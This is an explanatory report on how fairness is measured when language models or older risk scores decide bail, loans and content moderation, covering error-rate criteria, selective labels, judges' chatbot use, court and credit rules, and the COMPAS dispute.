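# Fairness of language model decisions on bail, loans and content moderation

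## How a language model decides about a person, and how fairness is measured

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on large amounts of text that answers a written prompt. Given the facts of an arrest, a loan application or an online comment, it can decide whether to release the person or set bail, approve or refuse the loan, or keep or remove the comment. Researchers who study fairness examine whether such decisions disadvantage some groups more than others, especially groups that share a protected attribute, meaning a characteristic such as race, sex, religion or age on which the law restricts unequal treatment. Statisticians and computer scientists developed most of the vocabulary for this work earlier, while studying simpler risk scores, and researchers now apply it, sometimes loosely, to language models.

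In the United States, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether the defendant may go home until trial on a promise to return (release on own recognizance) or must first deposit money (cash bail). *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (Steging and Zbiegień, 2026) reports that defendants who cannot pay make up roughly a third of people in American pretrial detention. This is a good reason to count cash bail, as well as outright detention, as an adverse decision, meaning the outcome a person wants to avoid. For a loan, the adverse decision is a refusal or a higher price. In content moderation, where a platform polices what its users post, it is the removal of a post.

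Each decision can be wrong in two ways, which harm different people. A needless adverse decision hurts the person it is about. A defendant who would have turned up in court sits in jail, a borrower who would have repaid goes without the loan, or a user's harmless comment is removed. A mistaken favourable decision mostly hurts others, such as the court that loses a hearing, the victim of a new crime, the lender, or the readers of an abusive post. Moderation is further complicated because the group at issue may be the people who write the posts or the people the posts are about.

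### From a case file to an answer

In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues prompted Llama 3, an open model from Meta, to decide bail as a judge in Dane County, Wisconsin. They instructed it to release the arrestee if the risk of unnecessary incarceration was too high, and to set cash bail if the risks of a missed court date, a new crime or a new violent crime were too high. The prompt then listed twelve characteristics of the arrestee, each with a label, a description and a value. Finally, they asked for a single digit, 0 for release or 1 for cash bail, followed by a detailed explanation. They removed randomness from the model's output, so the same prompt always gave the same answer.

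Nobody told the model what risk of absconding justifies jail, so its balance between jailing people needlessly and releasing people who will abscond comes from its training. A model of this type writes one word at a time, so an explanation that follows the digit cannot have helped to produce it.

Other researchers have the model write out its reasoning before its answer, which is called a chain of thought. *Guiding LLM Decision-Making with Fairness Reward Models* (Hall, Subbiah and colleagues, 2025) uses this method for both re-offending and moderation. One prompt tells the model to act as a risk assessor and label a defendant high or low risk, and another tells it to act as a moderator and keep or remove a comment. The model generates text partly at random, so the same case can get different reasoning and a different verdict on each run. In one chain about a defendant, the model mistook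 him for a juvenile, called age, race and sex neutral, and answered "low risk". In another, it described him as a 21-year-old Black man, linked that to higher re-offending rates, and answered "high risk". The paper also shows two chains about a comment on how hard life is for white heterosexual men in America. The comment reads like sarcasm, but neither chain mentions that it might be a joke. In one, the model took it as a sincere account of hardship and kept it, while in the other it found a claim of white superiority and removed it.

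Researchers can combine many chains into one decision by majority vote, and these tests used 32 chains. Hall and colleagues, citing earlier work, warn that language models' explanations often do not match the process behind the answer. A chain of reasoning that never mentions race therefore does not prove that race played no part in the decision.

The makers of a conventional risk score instead pick an outcome, collect past cases where it is known, and fit a formula that estimates its probability from a fixed list of facts. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) describes a credit scorecard as approximating Pr(default | X), the probability that an applicant with recorded attributes X will default. The lender refuses everyone whose estimated risk is above a chosen cut-off. A higher cut-off means fewer needless refusals but more defaults, and an auditor with access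 to the system can see where the lender set it. In Dane County, the judges' existing aid was a score of this kind, the Public Safety Assessment. It uses nine factors from criminal history and age to produce separate ratings for missed court dates, new crime and new violent crime, and a fixed formula converts the ratings into a recommendation. It does not use race or sex.

Llama 3 learned to continue text, not to predict missed court dates, so its answer about bail is a by-product of that training. A language model also has no fixed list of inputs, and will accept a police narrative, a surname or a turn of phrase. Any of these can be a proxy, which is information that partly reveals a protected attribute without being one itself.

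### Counting errors in two groups

Fairness is measured by comparing each decision with an event, such as a missed court date or a default, and the calculation is the same whatever produced the decision. This report follows Ben-Michael and colleagues in calling the adverse decision the "positive" prediction, even though it is unwelcome to the person concerned.

An invented example has 100 defendants in group A and 100 in group B, and assumes for now that we know what each would do if released. In group A, 40 would miss court, and in group B, 20 would. These shares, 40% and 20%, are the base rates. A model recommends cash bail for 42 people in group A and 21 in group B.

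| | Would attend court | Would miss court |
|---|---|---|
| Model recommends release | True negatives (TN): 48 in A, 74 in B | False negatives (FN): 10 in A, 5 in B |
| Model recommends cash bail | False positives (FP): 12 in A, 6 in B | True positives (TP): 30 in A, 15 in B |

Four rates follow from these counts, and each common fairness criterion requires one or two of them to be equal across groups.

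| Rate | Formula | Group A | Group B | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | TP / (TP + FN) | 30/40 = 75% | 15/20 = 75% | Equal opportunity |
| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 12/60 = 20% | 6/80 = 7.5% | Equalized odds, together with the true positive rate |
| Share with an adverse decision | (TP + FP) / everyone | 42/100 = 42% | 21/100 = 21% | Demographic parity |
| Share of adverse decisions that are right | TP / (TP + FP) | 30/42 = 71% | 15/21 = 71% | Predictive parity |

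In symbols, let Ŷ = 1 stand for an adverse decision, Y = 1 for the event and G for the group. The criteria then read:

- Demographic parity: Pr(Ŷ = 1 | G = A) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | G = B).
- Equal opportunity: Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = A) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = B).
- Equalized odds: Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = A) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = B), for y = 0 and for y = 1.
- Predictive parity: Pr(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, G = A) = Pr(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, G = B).

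The same 200 decisions therefore pass two tests and fail two. Recommendations of cash bail are right equally often in both groups, and the model catches the same share of those who would miss court. But among defendants who would have returned to court, those in group A face cash bail at more than two and a half times the rate of those in group B. Which of these facts matters most is a value judgment. When base rates differ, an imperfect predictor cannot in general satisfy both equalized odds and predictive parity, a conflict that dominated the argument over older risk scores.

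Demographic parity is the easiest criterion to compute because it doesn't require data on what anyone went on to do. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) criticized it in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, where they proposed equalized odds and equal opportunity. A lender can satisfy demographic parity by choosing borrowers carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as it approves the same percentage of each. A perfect forecaster always satisfies equalized odds, but in the example it would fail demographic parity because it would recommend cash bail for 40 people in A and 20 in B.

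Hall and colleagues calculate the equalized odds gap by adding the difference in true positive rates to the difference in false positive rates. In the example, the gap is 0 + 12.5 = 12.5 percentage points. Because the gap is a sum, it can reach 200 points, and a gap of 60 does not necessarily mean that either rate differs by 60.

Equal opportunity has a more serious ambiguity. Hardt and colleagues defined it for the favourable outcome, so that among people who would repay a loan, every group has the same chance of getting one. Tests of re-offending use the adverse outcome instead. They set Y = 1 for re-offending, so the criterion compares how often the model flags people who do re-offend. This leaves out the people who do not re-offend, who are the ones harmed by a needless adverse decision. In the invented example, the model satisfies the adverse version because it flags 75% of those who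 would miss court in each group. It fails the favourable version because it would release 80% of those who would attend court in group A and 92.5% in group B. A claim that a model "satisfies equal opportunity" therefore means little unless the reader knows which outcome the researchers used.

### Same case, different person

None of these criteria can show why a gap exists. Hardt and colleagues call them "oblivious" because they depend only on decisions, outcomes and group membership. Two systems with quite different inner workings can therefore have identical tables of these three variables.

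Under the law, the reason for a decision matters, at least in part. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected attribute, as a model would if it raised its estimate of risk on reading the word "Black". Disparate impact means using a neutral rule that burdens one group more without adequate justification. Counting prior arrests might be an example in a city where police stop one group more often. Hardt and colleagues cite one attempt to measure disparate impact, which borrows an "80% rule" from the legal literature and flags cases where one group's rate of favourable decisions is at most 80% of the other's. In the example the rates are 58% and 79%, a ratio of 73%, so the decisions would be flagged, though the ratio doesn't show whether the rule is justified.

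Avoiding disparate treatment can conflict with reducing disparate impact. Deleting the protected attribute from the input to prevent disparate treatment still leaves proxies for it, and *Fairness in Information Access Systems* (2021) states that this "fairness through unawareness" does not work. The same survey reports an argument by Lipton, McAuley and Chouldechova that the most effective way to reduce disparate impact is to treat groups differently on purpose. Hardt and colleagues' method can do this by applying a different cut-off to each group.

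Individual fairness requires that two people who are similar with respect to a task get similar treatment, a principle Dwork and colleagues set out in *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011). Formally, if d(i, j) is the distance between two people and D(f(i), f(j)) is the distance between their chances of each outcome, then D(f(i), f(j)) must not exceed d(i, j) for any pair i and j. The difficulty is defining d, because someone has to decide which people count as similar for a loan or a bail hearing. As *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) points out, what counts as similar in one context may not in another.

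Most tests of language models avoid this problem by using a narrow version of individual fairness, which requires the answer to stay the same when only the protected attribute changes. In a paired test, the researcher submits the same case twice with one detail altered, such as race, and compares the answers. The researcher doesn't need to know how the case turned out, so the method works for bail, loans and posts. If the model's output is partly random, the researcher also has to measure how often the answer changes when the same case is resubmitted unaltered.

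*Data Quality in Edge Machine Learning* (2024) describes counterfactual fairness, a stricter standard than a paired test. It compares a person with the person they would have been had the protected attribute been different. Working out who that would be requires a causal model. Someone of another race might have grown up in another district, with a different police presence and a different arrest record, but a paired test that swaps one word on the page leaves those details unchanged. A model can therefore pass every paired test and still produce the unequal false positive rates of the example, if the records of group A contain more of whatever the model penalises.

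### Outcomes that nobody sees

The invented example assumed that somebody knows what every defendant would do if released. In practice, the outcome is visible only for people who were released or got the loan, so earlier decisions determine which outcomes anyone can later use to judge a decision. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), by Lakkaraju and colleagues, gave this gap in the data its usual name, selective labels.

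Figures in *Simple rules for complex decisions* (2017) show roughly how large the gap is. Judges released 69% of defendants on their own recognizance, and 15% of these missed court. The judges set bail for the remaining 31%, and only 45% of that group got out. About 17% of all defendants therefore stayed in jail, and there is no way to know how many of them would have come back to court. They probably differ from the defendants who got out. Of the whole bail group, 9% missed court, or a fifth of those who got out, so the judges seem to have set bail for somewhat riskier people.

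Steging and Zbiegień met the problem in 90,732 Pennsylvania court cases from 2016 to 2020. Of the defendants whom judges had denied bail, 0.01% failed to appear, typically because they had escaped or died. A program that learned from these records as they stand would conclude that the people judges trusted least are the most reliable of all. The two researchers compared five ways of handling such cases:

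- keep the recorded labels, as if jailed defendants would have appeared anyway;
- label all of them as failures to appear, on the assumption that the judge was right;
- leave them out;
- leave them out, but give extra weight to released defendants whose cases look like ones that usually end in detention;
- fill in the outcomes of the most similar released defendants.

Each method relies on an assumption that cannot be tested with the data. The choice of method changed the predictions more than the choice among three types of statistical model, although the reweighting in the fourth method made almost no difference compared with the third. Steging and Zbiegień left the effect on fairness measures to later work.

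Suppose that, in the example of the two groups, everyone with cash bail stays in jail. For group A the court then sees 58 outcomes, 48 appearances and 10 absences, but not that 30 of the other 42 people would have missed court and 12 would have attended. The false positive rate could be anywhere from zero, if all 42 would have missed court, to 42 out of 90, or 47%, if all would have attended. For group B the range runs from zero to 21 out of 95, or 22%. The true rates, 20% for group A and 7.5% for group B, lie inside these ranges, but so do pairs of rates in which group B has the higher rate.

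Lending has the same gap. D’Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls consulting for a company that wanted to automate small loans. When the program rejected a loan that a human officer had approved, the repayment record showed whether the borrower defaulted as predicted. But there was no repayment record to check if the officer had refused a loan that the program would have approved. D’Amour also observes that the lender bears the visible losses from bad loans, while refusing someone who would have repaid is an invisible error that harms the applicant. This makes fairness harder to study, because the hidden error is the one that a rejected group would complain about.

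Testing a scorecard only on accepted applicants also makes it look better than it is, as Kozodoi and colleagues explain, because an earlier screening rated those applicants least risky. Statistical corrections can help if the recorded attributes explain who got a loan. They fail if a loan officer acted on something outside the record, such as a court judgment against the applicant that the score did not include. A lender can avoid these problems by lending to some applicants at random and waiting to see who repays, but a court can hardly release defendants at random. Kozodoi and colleagues had a sample of randomly approved loans from a real lender. The only earlier studies they could name with anything similar were those by Banasik, Crook and co-authors.

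Records of past bail and loan decisions don't show how people who were detained or refused a loan would have behaved. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) finds this gap wherever earlier decisions screened people in or out. It affects any program tested on such records, including a language model. Content moderation doesn't have even these partial records of outcomes, because no later event shows whether a post deserved removal. Researchers instead score moderation decisions as right or wrong against labels that people have given to posts, which serve as the ground truth.

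| Setting | What an observer can see after a favourable decision | What an observer can see after an adverse decision |
|---|---|---|
| Release before trial | Whether the defendant came to court, and any new arrest | For a defendant who pays bail, the same; for one in jail, nothing about conduct in freedom |
| Loan | Repayment or default | After a refusal, nothing; after a dearer loan, repayment or default at that price |
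| Post on a platform | The text, which people can label; no event that settles whether it broke the rules | The text, if the platform keeps it; again no event that settles the matter |

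## Where language models are used or proposed for bail, lending and moderation

Content moderation is the only one of the three settings where large companies openly say that language models help decide individual cases. A few judges have asked chatbots about bail law, but the known court orders do not show a chatbot choosing between jail and release. Banks use language models for many other tasks, but researchers who study lending do not describe banks letting the models approve loans. Most tests on bail and loans therefore put the model in a role that courts and banks have not announced giving it.

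### Judges who asked a chatbot about bail

The best-documented case comes from India. On 27 March 2023, Justice Anoop Chitkara of the Punjab and Haryana High Court refused bail to Jaswinder Singh, whom the police had accused of joining an attack with a sharp weapon that killed one man and badly injured another. According to The Leaflet's *Bail to a person accused of cruel death?*, the judge asked ChatGPT, "What is the jurisprudence on bail when the assailants have assaulted with cruelty?" He did not give ChatGPT Singh's name or any facts about him.

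A judge could have quoted the three-paragraph reply in support of either granting or refusing bail. According to its opening, a judge may refuse bail or set a very high amount for people charged with cruel violence, because they may count as dangerous or likely to flee. It ended with the presumption of innocence and the right to bail unless there are compelling reasons against it.

Chitkara put the exchange in his order under the heading "Post-Reasoning". He added that it was not an opinion on the merits and that the trial court should not refer to it. He said he refused bail because the attack was ferocious and Singh had a history of two attempted murders, which left him unconvinced that Singh would stay out of trouble and come back to court.

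How much the chatbot influenced the decision is still disputed. In The Christian Science Monitor's *AI in the courtroom*, Chitkara said that he had not relied on it to decide. He wanted a summary of the case law because he wondered whether he was leaning too heavily on his own "consistent view" that unusual cruelty counts against bail. The same article opens by describing him as a judge who used ChatGPT to help justify his reasoning, which is different from checking it. SCC Online, an Indian legal publisher, argues that he had already decided the application in eight paragraphs and mentioned the chatbot only to discard it. That is the most natural reading, though he may not have reasoned in the order he wrote.

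Two days later, Judge Muhammad Amir Munir of Phalia, a town in Pakistan, similarly put questions to GPT-4 in a bail case. His order, *The State Versus AM (a juvenile)* (Munir, 2023), allowed bail for a boy of about 13. The complainant's side alleged that the boy had taken a nine-year-old boy to a deserted place and tried to sexually assault him at gunpoint. Dawn's *What judge’s experiment with GPT4 tells us about applications for AI* reports that Munir asked the questions after compiling the order. The first, which the Pakistan Observer printed, was whether a juvenile of 13 is entitled to bail after arrest in Pakistan. Soch Fact Check obtained the judgment and concluded that ChatGPT neither made the decision nor helped to make it.

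Both judges asked about the law in general. Apart from the boy's age, they gave the model no personal details that could have led to unequal treatment, so these orders are poor evidence of whether the model is biased. A general answer that leans towards detention can still do harm, but it would count against every defendant alike.

The Monitor also describes a hearing in Bolivia that came closer to a decision on particular facts. Three journalists were accused of posting photos of a victim of violence without her permission. The judges asked ChatGPT whether journalists had a "legitimate public interest" in posting such pictures, and it answered that doing so violated the person's privacy and dignity. The judges then ordered the photos removed from social media. According to the court record, ChatGPT does not replace jurists but can help to "clarify certain concepts". Raquel Guerrero, the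 journalists' lawyer, called its use arbitrary and objected that a chatbot will give the answer a questioner wants if the question is phrased the right way. Much of the dispute depended on how the question was worded because, according to Guerrero, the woman had consented to the photos and later denied it.

These exchanges are public because the judges put them on the record. Lord Justice Birss, of the Court of Appeal of England and Wales, reportedly used a ChatGPT summary of an area of law in a judgment and, according to SCC Online, disclosed this only later, at a Law Society conference. In the United States, two federal judges admitted that their staff had drafted orders with ChatGPT and Perplexity, according to the Legal Insurrection blog post *Judges Admit Staff Used AI in Error Filled Court Orders*. The orders were full of mistakes and might never have attracted attention without them.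 A review by Daniel Ho and Helena Lyng-Olsen found that American courts use AI for judicial as well as administrative tasks. The Verge's *All rise for JudgeGPT* (2026), which covers the review, describes most of this use as going unnoticed. The few known bail orders therefore don't show that judges rarely consult chatbots about bail, or that judges who don't disclose it ask equally harmless questions.

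### Court rules on chatbots and risk scores

Indian courts have since moved from experimenting with AI to restricting it. On 4 April 2026 the Gujarat High Court released a policy that forbids AI in any form of decision-making. ThePrint's *Gujarat HC bars AI use in decision-making, judgment drafting* (2026) lists bail and sentencing considerations among the prohibited uses. According to Gujarat Samachar's *Gujarat High Court releases strict policy on use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the policy applies to judicial officers, court staff, legal assistants and interns in the High Court and the district courts.

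Two days later Chitkara's own court followed. ThePrint's *Punjab and Haryana HC bars judicial officers from using AI tools* (2026) reports that the court's registrar-general wrote to the district and sessions judges of Punjab, Haryana and Chandigarh to bar the judges under them from using ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot or similar tools to write judgments or do legal research. The court would view any violation "seriously", according to Bar and Bench. Chitkara's 2023 question was legal research in the ordinary sense, so a district judge who asked it today would break the rule. The letter is addressed to the lower courts and does not mention the High Court's own judges.

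A national rule is still in the works. On 3 June 2026 a committee of the country's highest court published a draft for comment, the Supreme Court of India's *Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Courts, 2026* (2026). The draft separates two uses that public debate tends to run together:

- **Legal research and summaries of documents.** Courts may use AI for these with prior written approval and human checking. AI may even offer advice on a question the judge has to decide, provided the judge evaluates it independently.
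- **Risk scoring.** The draft defines this as giving a person a numerical or categorical score that estimates the probability of some future behaviour, such as a new offence or a missed court date. It bans such scores for any purpose, names bail eligibility and flight risk as examples, and allows no authority to relax the ban. A separate clause forbids any use of AI to predict the conduct of an accused person.

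Under these rules, a judge could ask an approved system Chitkara's question. The rules would prohibit the prompt that Ben-Michael and colleagues gave Llama 3, because it included instructions to weigh the risks of a missed court date and a new crime. The ban applies regardless of bias, so a score with identical error rates for every caste and religion would still be unlawful.

The draft had no legal force when it appeared, and Jagran, a Hindi-language newspaper, still called it a draft in an article from about late November 2026. D. Y. Chandrachud, a former Chief Justice of India, argued for the same position in a speech on 28 November 2026. Jha reports in *Bail can't be based on probability scores* that Chandrachud wants no probability scores in matters of personal liberty and wants courts to tell litigants whenever AI is used in their cases. The speech is not binding, but such disclosure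 would deal directly with undisclosed use.

Other courts have not gone as far. Pakistan's Supreme Court warned in 2025 of bias in AI-assisted bail and sentencing tools and held that AI cannot substitute for a judge's decision, according to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice (2026). It encouraged clear guidelines but did not impose a ban. In England and Wales, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* was on the judiciary's website by mid-October 2026. Sir Colin Birss, the judge who had found ChatGPT's summary "jolly useful", issued the statement. According to Scottish Legal News' *England*, it says AI may support court work but may not replace judges' decisions.

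American rules on pretrial release date from the era of risk scores. More than 60 jurisdictions use a risk assessment tool, according to *Are Pretrial Risk Assessment Tools Setting the Stage for AI Judges?*, an undated page from The Bail Project, a charity that pays bail for defendants and opposes the tools. The tools it describes are statistical models, and the charity says that a computer in the judge's seat is "not happening yet". In 2024 Utah passed HB 366, which forbids using an algorithm or risk score to decide pretrial release, sentencing or parole without human intervention and review. Its sponsor, Karianne Lisonbee, complained to Gross (2024), in *As AI takes the helm of decision making*, that such tools give a judge only limited information about a defendant. A language model could read the whole file, which would meet her complaint but also expose the model to every proxy for a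 protected trait that the file contains. The law also does not say how much review is enough, and a judge who glances at a recommendation and signs has arguably reviewed it.

### Tools sold to prosecutors

Language models may influence bail hearings through prosecutors before judges start using them. A judge who sets bail usually looks at the charge, and companies now sell software that helps draft charges. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Pulvino, Sutton and Naddeo, 2026) quotes one vendor, ProsecutionAI, which offers "a first draft of potential charges" and promises to turn a day of work into an hour. Another, Callidus, advertises help with motions, witness lists and sentencing memoranda. These are sales claims and don't show how many offices have bought the products or how closely lawyers check the drafts.

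Pulvino and colleagues report that some prosecutors' offices already say they use AI to draft charging documents and analyse evidence. They expect heavy caseloads to encourage more of this. Staff numbers in American prosecutors' offices grew by only about 5% between 2005 and 2020, while incoming criminal cases have risen by about 5% a year since the drop of 2020. They also warn that specialised products advertised as less biased often run on the same general models as other products. In their experiment, they used one of those general models, a version of ChatGPT, to write more than 140,000 memos on real police reports.

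The judge would receive a charge drafted this way as the prosecutor's own work. A rule like Utah's, which covers an algorithm used in the release decision, might not apply to it. An auditor who examined only the judge's decisions would treat differences in charges as differences between the cases.

### What lenders say they do

Financial firms openly discuss AI but seldom say how a language model affects a particular loan application. Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, cite surveys by the Bank of England and the consultancy McKinsey in which 75% to 80% of firms use AI, and the use of generative models is growing fastest. More than 60% plan to adopt AI soon for high-stakes work such as fraud detection and credit risk assessment. About half say they only partly understand the AI they use.

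These figures are easy to overinterpret because "AI" here includes the statistical learning methods that lenders have used for years, and a firm with one customer chatbot counts the same as a firm that automates everything. In the Bank of England's 2024 survey, foundation models, which include language models, made up 17% of reported uses, and only 2% of uses involved fully autonomous decisions. JPMorgan, the largest American bank, told investors that it had more than 300 AI uses in production and that thousands of its employees had language model tools, but these numbers do not show how many of those uses affect who gets a loan.

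Bowen and colleagues, who tested language models on mortgage underwriting, do not expect lenders to use off-the-shelf models for this task directly. They treat it as a testbed for other uses. Cook and Kazinnik (2025), in *Social Group Bias in AI Finance*, also say that lenders do not normally let a language model make the decision, and they call their set-up a "what-if" scenario and a worst case. They report that AI increasingly supports credit scoring and the valuation of collateral. They expect banks to prefer open models run on their own computers, because customers' data then stays inside the bank. If banks do, outsiders will find it hard to learn even which model a bank uses.

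Donald Bowen told Gross in October 2024, "These are going to be used by firms." This is a researcher's forecast and does not show that firms were already using them.

A model can affect who gets a loan without approving or refusing applications. If it summarises an applicant's bank statements, the loan officer may see only the irregularities it picked out. If it answers customers' questions, it may encourage one person to apply and discourage another. Comparing approval rates would not detect this, because the person who was discouraged never appears in the lender's records as an applicant. Bowen and colleagues point out that customer service chatbots routinely have access to names and locations, both of which can act as proxies for race.

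### What platforms say they do

Older automatic moderation filters learn each category of forbidden post from thousands of labelled examples, so changing the rules requires new labels and retraining. With a language model, a platform can put the written rules in the prompt and change them by editing the text. In October 2025, OpenAI released two open models for this purpose, called gpt-oss-safeguard. The developer supplies a policy and a post, and the model reasons in writing before classifying the post. OpenAI cautioned that a filter trained on many good examples can still do better. Because anyone can download the models, a platform can run them without telling OpenAI or its own users.

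Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, said in January 2025 that it had begun using language models to give a second opinion on some content before taking action against it. In May 2025 it added that the models also removed some posts from the queue for human review when they were highly confident that the posts broke no rules.

The two uses carry different risks. A second opinion that can only stop a removal will reduce the number of harmless posts taken down, but people who write in a dialect may benefit less if the model recognises a joke more readily in standard English. When a model clears posts from the queue, no human moderator sees the abuse it misses, and the people attacked in those posts are harmed. Meta's announcements confirm that its system is in use, but they describe it in general terms and give no error rates for different groups of users, so they do not show whether it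 is fair.

### Laws on credit, courts and platforms

Lending has the oldest rules. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 forbids American lenders to discriminate by race, sex, religion, age and several other attributes, and requires them to give rejected applicants reasons. As Bowen and colleagues explain, mortgage lenders collect data on protected attributes so that they and others can examine decisions afterwards, but may not use the data to make those decisions. The Act applies whether the refusal came from a loan officer, a scorecard or a language model.

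Federal protection against disparate impact is now much less secure. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate impact rules. In November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed removing disparate impact from the regulation it writes under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. This matters for language models because a lender that never shows the model anyone's race may be safe from a charge of disparate treatment, even if proxies for race in the file cause it to refuse one group far more often.

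States can act under their own laws. In July 2025 the attorney general of Massachusetts announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student loan company. The state alleged that Earnest's underwriting model used the default rates of applicants' colleges, which disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants, and that the company had not tested its models for disparate impact. No court tried these allegations. They concern an underwriting algorithm rather than a language model, but a language model that reads the name of a college on an application has the same information.

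Gross counted four states with laws against algorithmic discrimination in October 2024: Utah, California, Colorado and Illinois. None of the listed laws addresses lending. The Utah and California laws deal with pretrial risk tools, the Colorado law covers insurers, and the Illinois law covers video interviews for jobs. Colorado passed a broader AI law in 2024 that explicitly includes lending, but in August 2025 the legislature postponed its start.

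The European Union's AI Act regulates systems by their intended purpose. Its high-risk uses include assessing a person's creditworthiness, though not detecting financial fraud, and helping judges research and interpret facts and law. Providers of such systems must manage risks, examine their training data for bias and allow for human oversight. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start of these duties, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed deferring them by up to sixteen months. A general-purpose chatbot that a judge consults is hard to classify under this scheme, because its maker did not design it for courts.

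Content moderation is not on the high-risk list. A separate law, the Digital Services Act, requires platforms that remove or restrict a European user's post to tell the user why and whether they used automated means. A defendant in Chandigarh or a borrower in Ohio, by contrast, may never be told that a chatbot played a part in the decision. But "automated means" includes keyword filters as well as language models, and the requirement applies only when the platform acts against a post. If a model wrongly clears an abusive post from the review queue, the platform does not have to give the person targeted any such explanation.

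## What records of older risk scores showed about re-offending and credit

Courts and lenders were using statistical risk scores long before language models existed, and researchers have compared those scores with later arrests and defaults. The best-known dispute concerns COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a commercial tool made by Northpointe, now called equivant. Courts use it to rate a person's risk of re-offending from 1 to 10. Dartmouth College's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018) reports that COMPAS had rated more than a million offenders by then.

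### The COMPAS scores in Broward County

In May 2016 journalists at ProPublica, a nonprofit news organisation, reported that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (Larson, Mattu and colleagues, 2016) describes their method. They used a public records request to get the scores of all 18,610 people rated in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. They kept the 11,757 people rated before trial, because the county mainly used the scores to decide whom to release. They then searched court records up to 1 April 2016 for new arrests, matching people by name and date of birth. When they checked 400 random cases, 3.75% of the matches were wrong.

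ProPublica counted defendants as re-offenders if they were arrested for a new crime within two years, excluding traffic tickets and arrests for missing court. It removed people with less than two years of information, which left 7,214 defendants. It treated medium scores (5 to 7) and high scores (8 to 10) as predictions of re-offending because Northpointe wrote in its guide that supervision agencies take more interest in these scores than in low ones.

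| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Low score, no new arrest | 990 | 1,139 |
| Medium or high score, no new arrest | 805 | 349 |
| Low score, new arrest | 532 | 461 |
| Medium or high score, new arrest | 1,369 | 505 |
| Base rate of new arrest | 51.4% | 39.4% |
| False positive rate | 44.8% | 23.5% |
| True positive rate | 72.0% | 52.3% |
| Share of adverse predictions that proved right | 63.0% | 59.1% |

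Among defendants with no new arrest, Black people were nearly twice as likely as white people to have had a medium or high score. Among re-offenders, 48% of white people had a low score, compared with 28% of Black people. When ProPublica counted only high scores as adverse, the false positive rate for Black defendants was about three times the rate for white defendants. Black defendants were still 45% more likely to get a medium or high score when the journalists compared people of the same age and sex with similar criminal histories and the same later record of arrest or no arrest.

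A false positive in this table refers to a defendant's risk score and does not mean the defendant was jailed. Judges made the decisions, and a defendant had to be free for a good part of the two years to have much chance of being arrested again.

Northpointe replied the same year, in a paper by Dieterich and colleagues, that ProPublica had made the wrong comparison. Among people whom COMPAS rated as risky, the company found that about the same share of each race went on to re-offend, as the last row of the table shows. Flores and colleagues made a similar defence based on calibration, which requires that people with the same score re-offend equally often whatever their group. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, found both defences roughly correct, since COMPAS was approximately calibrated and satisfied predictive parity at every cut-off from 4 upwards.

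ProPublica's finding held up too. Chouldechova found that the error rates were still clearly unequal at a cut-off of 7, which some critics preferred because they thought ProPublica's was too low. A cut-off that high also means missing many re-offenders, and published estimates rate missing one as between 2.6 and more than 15 times as serious as a false alarm.

Northpointe and ProPublica therefore calculated different rates from the same table. Northpointe looked at how often people with a given score went on to re-offend, which is what a judge looking at a score wants to know. ProPublica grouped people by whether they had re-offended and then checked what scores they had been given, which matters more to a defendant who would have stayed out of trouble.

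### Why unequal base rates force the measures apart

Chouldechova showed that no tool could have satisfied both sides in Broward County unless it predicted perfectly. The proof uses only the definitions of the rates. In a group of N people with base rate p, pN people re-offend. TPR is the true positive rate, FPR is the false positive rate, and PPV is the share of adverse predictions that are correct.

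The tool flags TPR × pN of the re-offenders, and these are the true positives. For each of them there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives, because PPV is the share of flagged people who re-offend. The number of false positives is therefore TPR × pN × (1 − PPV)/PPV. Dividing by the (1 − p)N people who do not re-offend gives the identity:

FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × TPR

The Broward figures fit it exactly, apart from rounding:

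| | p/(1 − p) | (1 − PPV)/PPV | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black defendants | 1.059 | 0.588 | 0.720 | 0.448 |
| White defendants | 0.649 | 0.691 | 0.523 | 0.235 |

The false positive rate for Black defendants is 1.91 times the rate for white defendants. This ratio is the product of three factors. The difference in base rates of re-offending contributes a factor of 1.63. The tool also flagged a larger share of Black re-offenders than of white re-offenders, which contributes 1.38. Flagged Black defendants were slightly more likely to re-offend than flagged white defendants, which lowers the ratio by contributing a factor of 0.85.

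Suppose Northpointe had changed COMPAS so that, in both groups, 61% of the defendants it flagged as likely to re-offend did so (PPV) and it flagged 63% of those who re-offended (TPR). These were the figures for all 7,214 defendants. The false positive rates would still have been 42% for Black defendants and 26% for white defendants. To equalise those rates as well without changing PPV, the tool would have had to flag Black re-offenders at only 61% of the rate for white re-offenders. For example, if it flagged 52% of white re-offenders, it could flag only 32% of Black re-offenders.

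A court could instead give up predictive parity. A higher cut-off for Black defendants would lower both their false positive rate and their true positive rate, bringing each closer to the rate for white defendants. But a Black defendant labelled risky would then be more likely to re-offend than a white defendant with the same label, and the court would be deliberately treating people differently by race.

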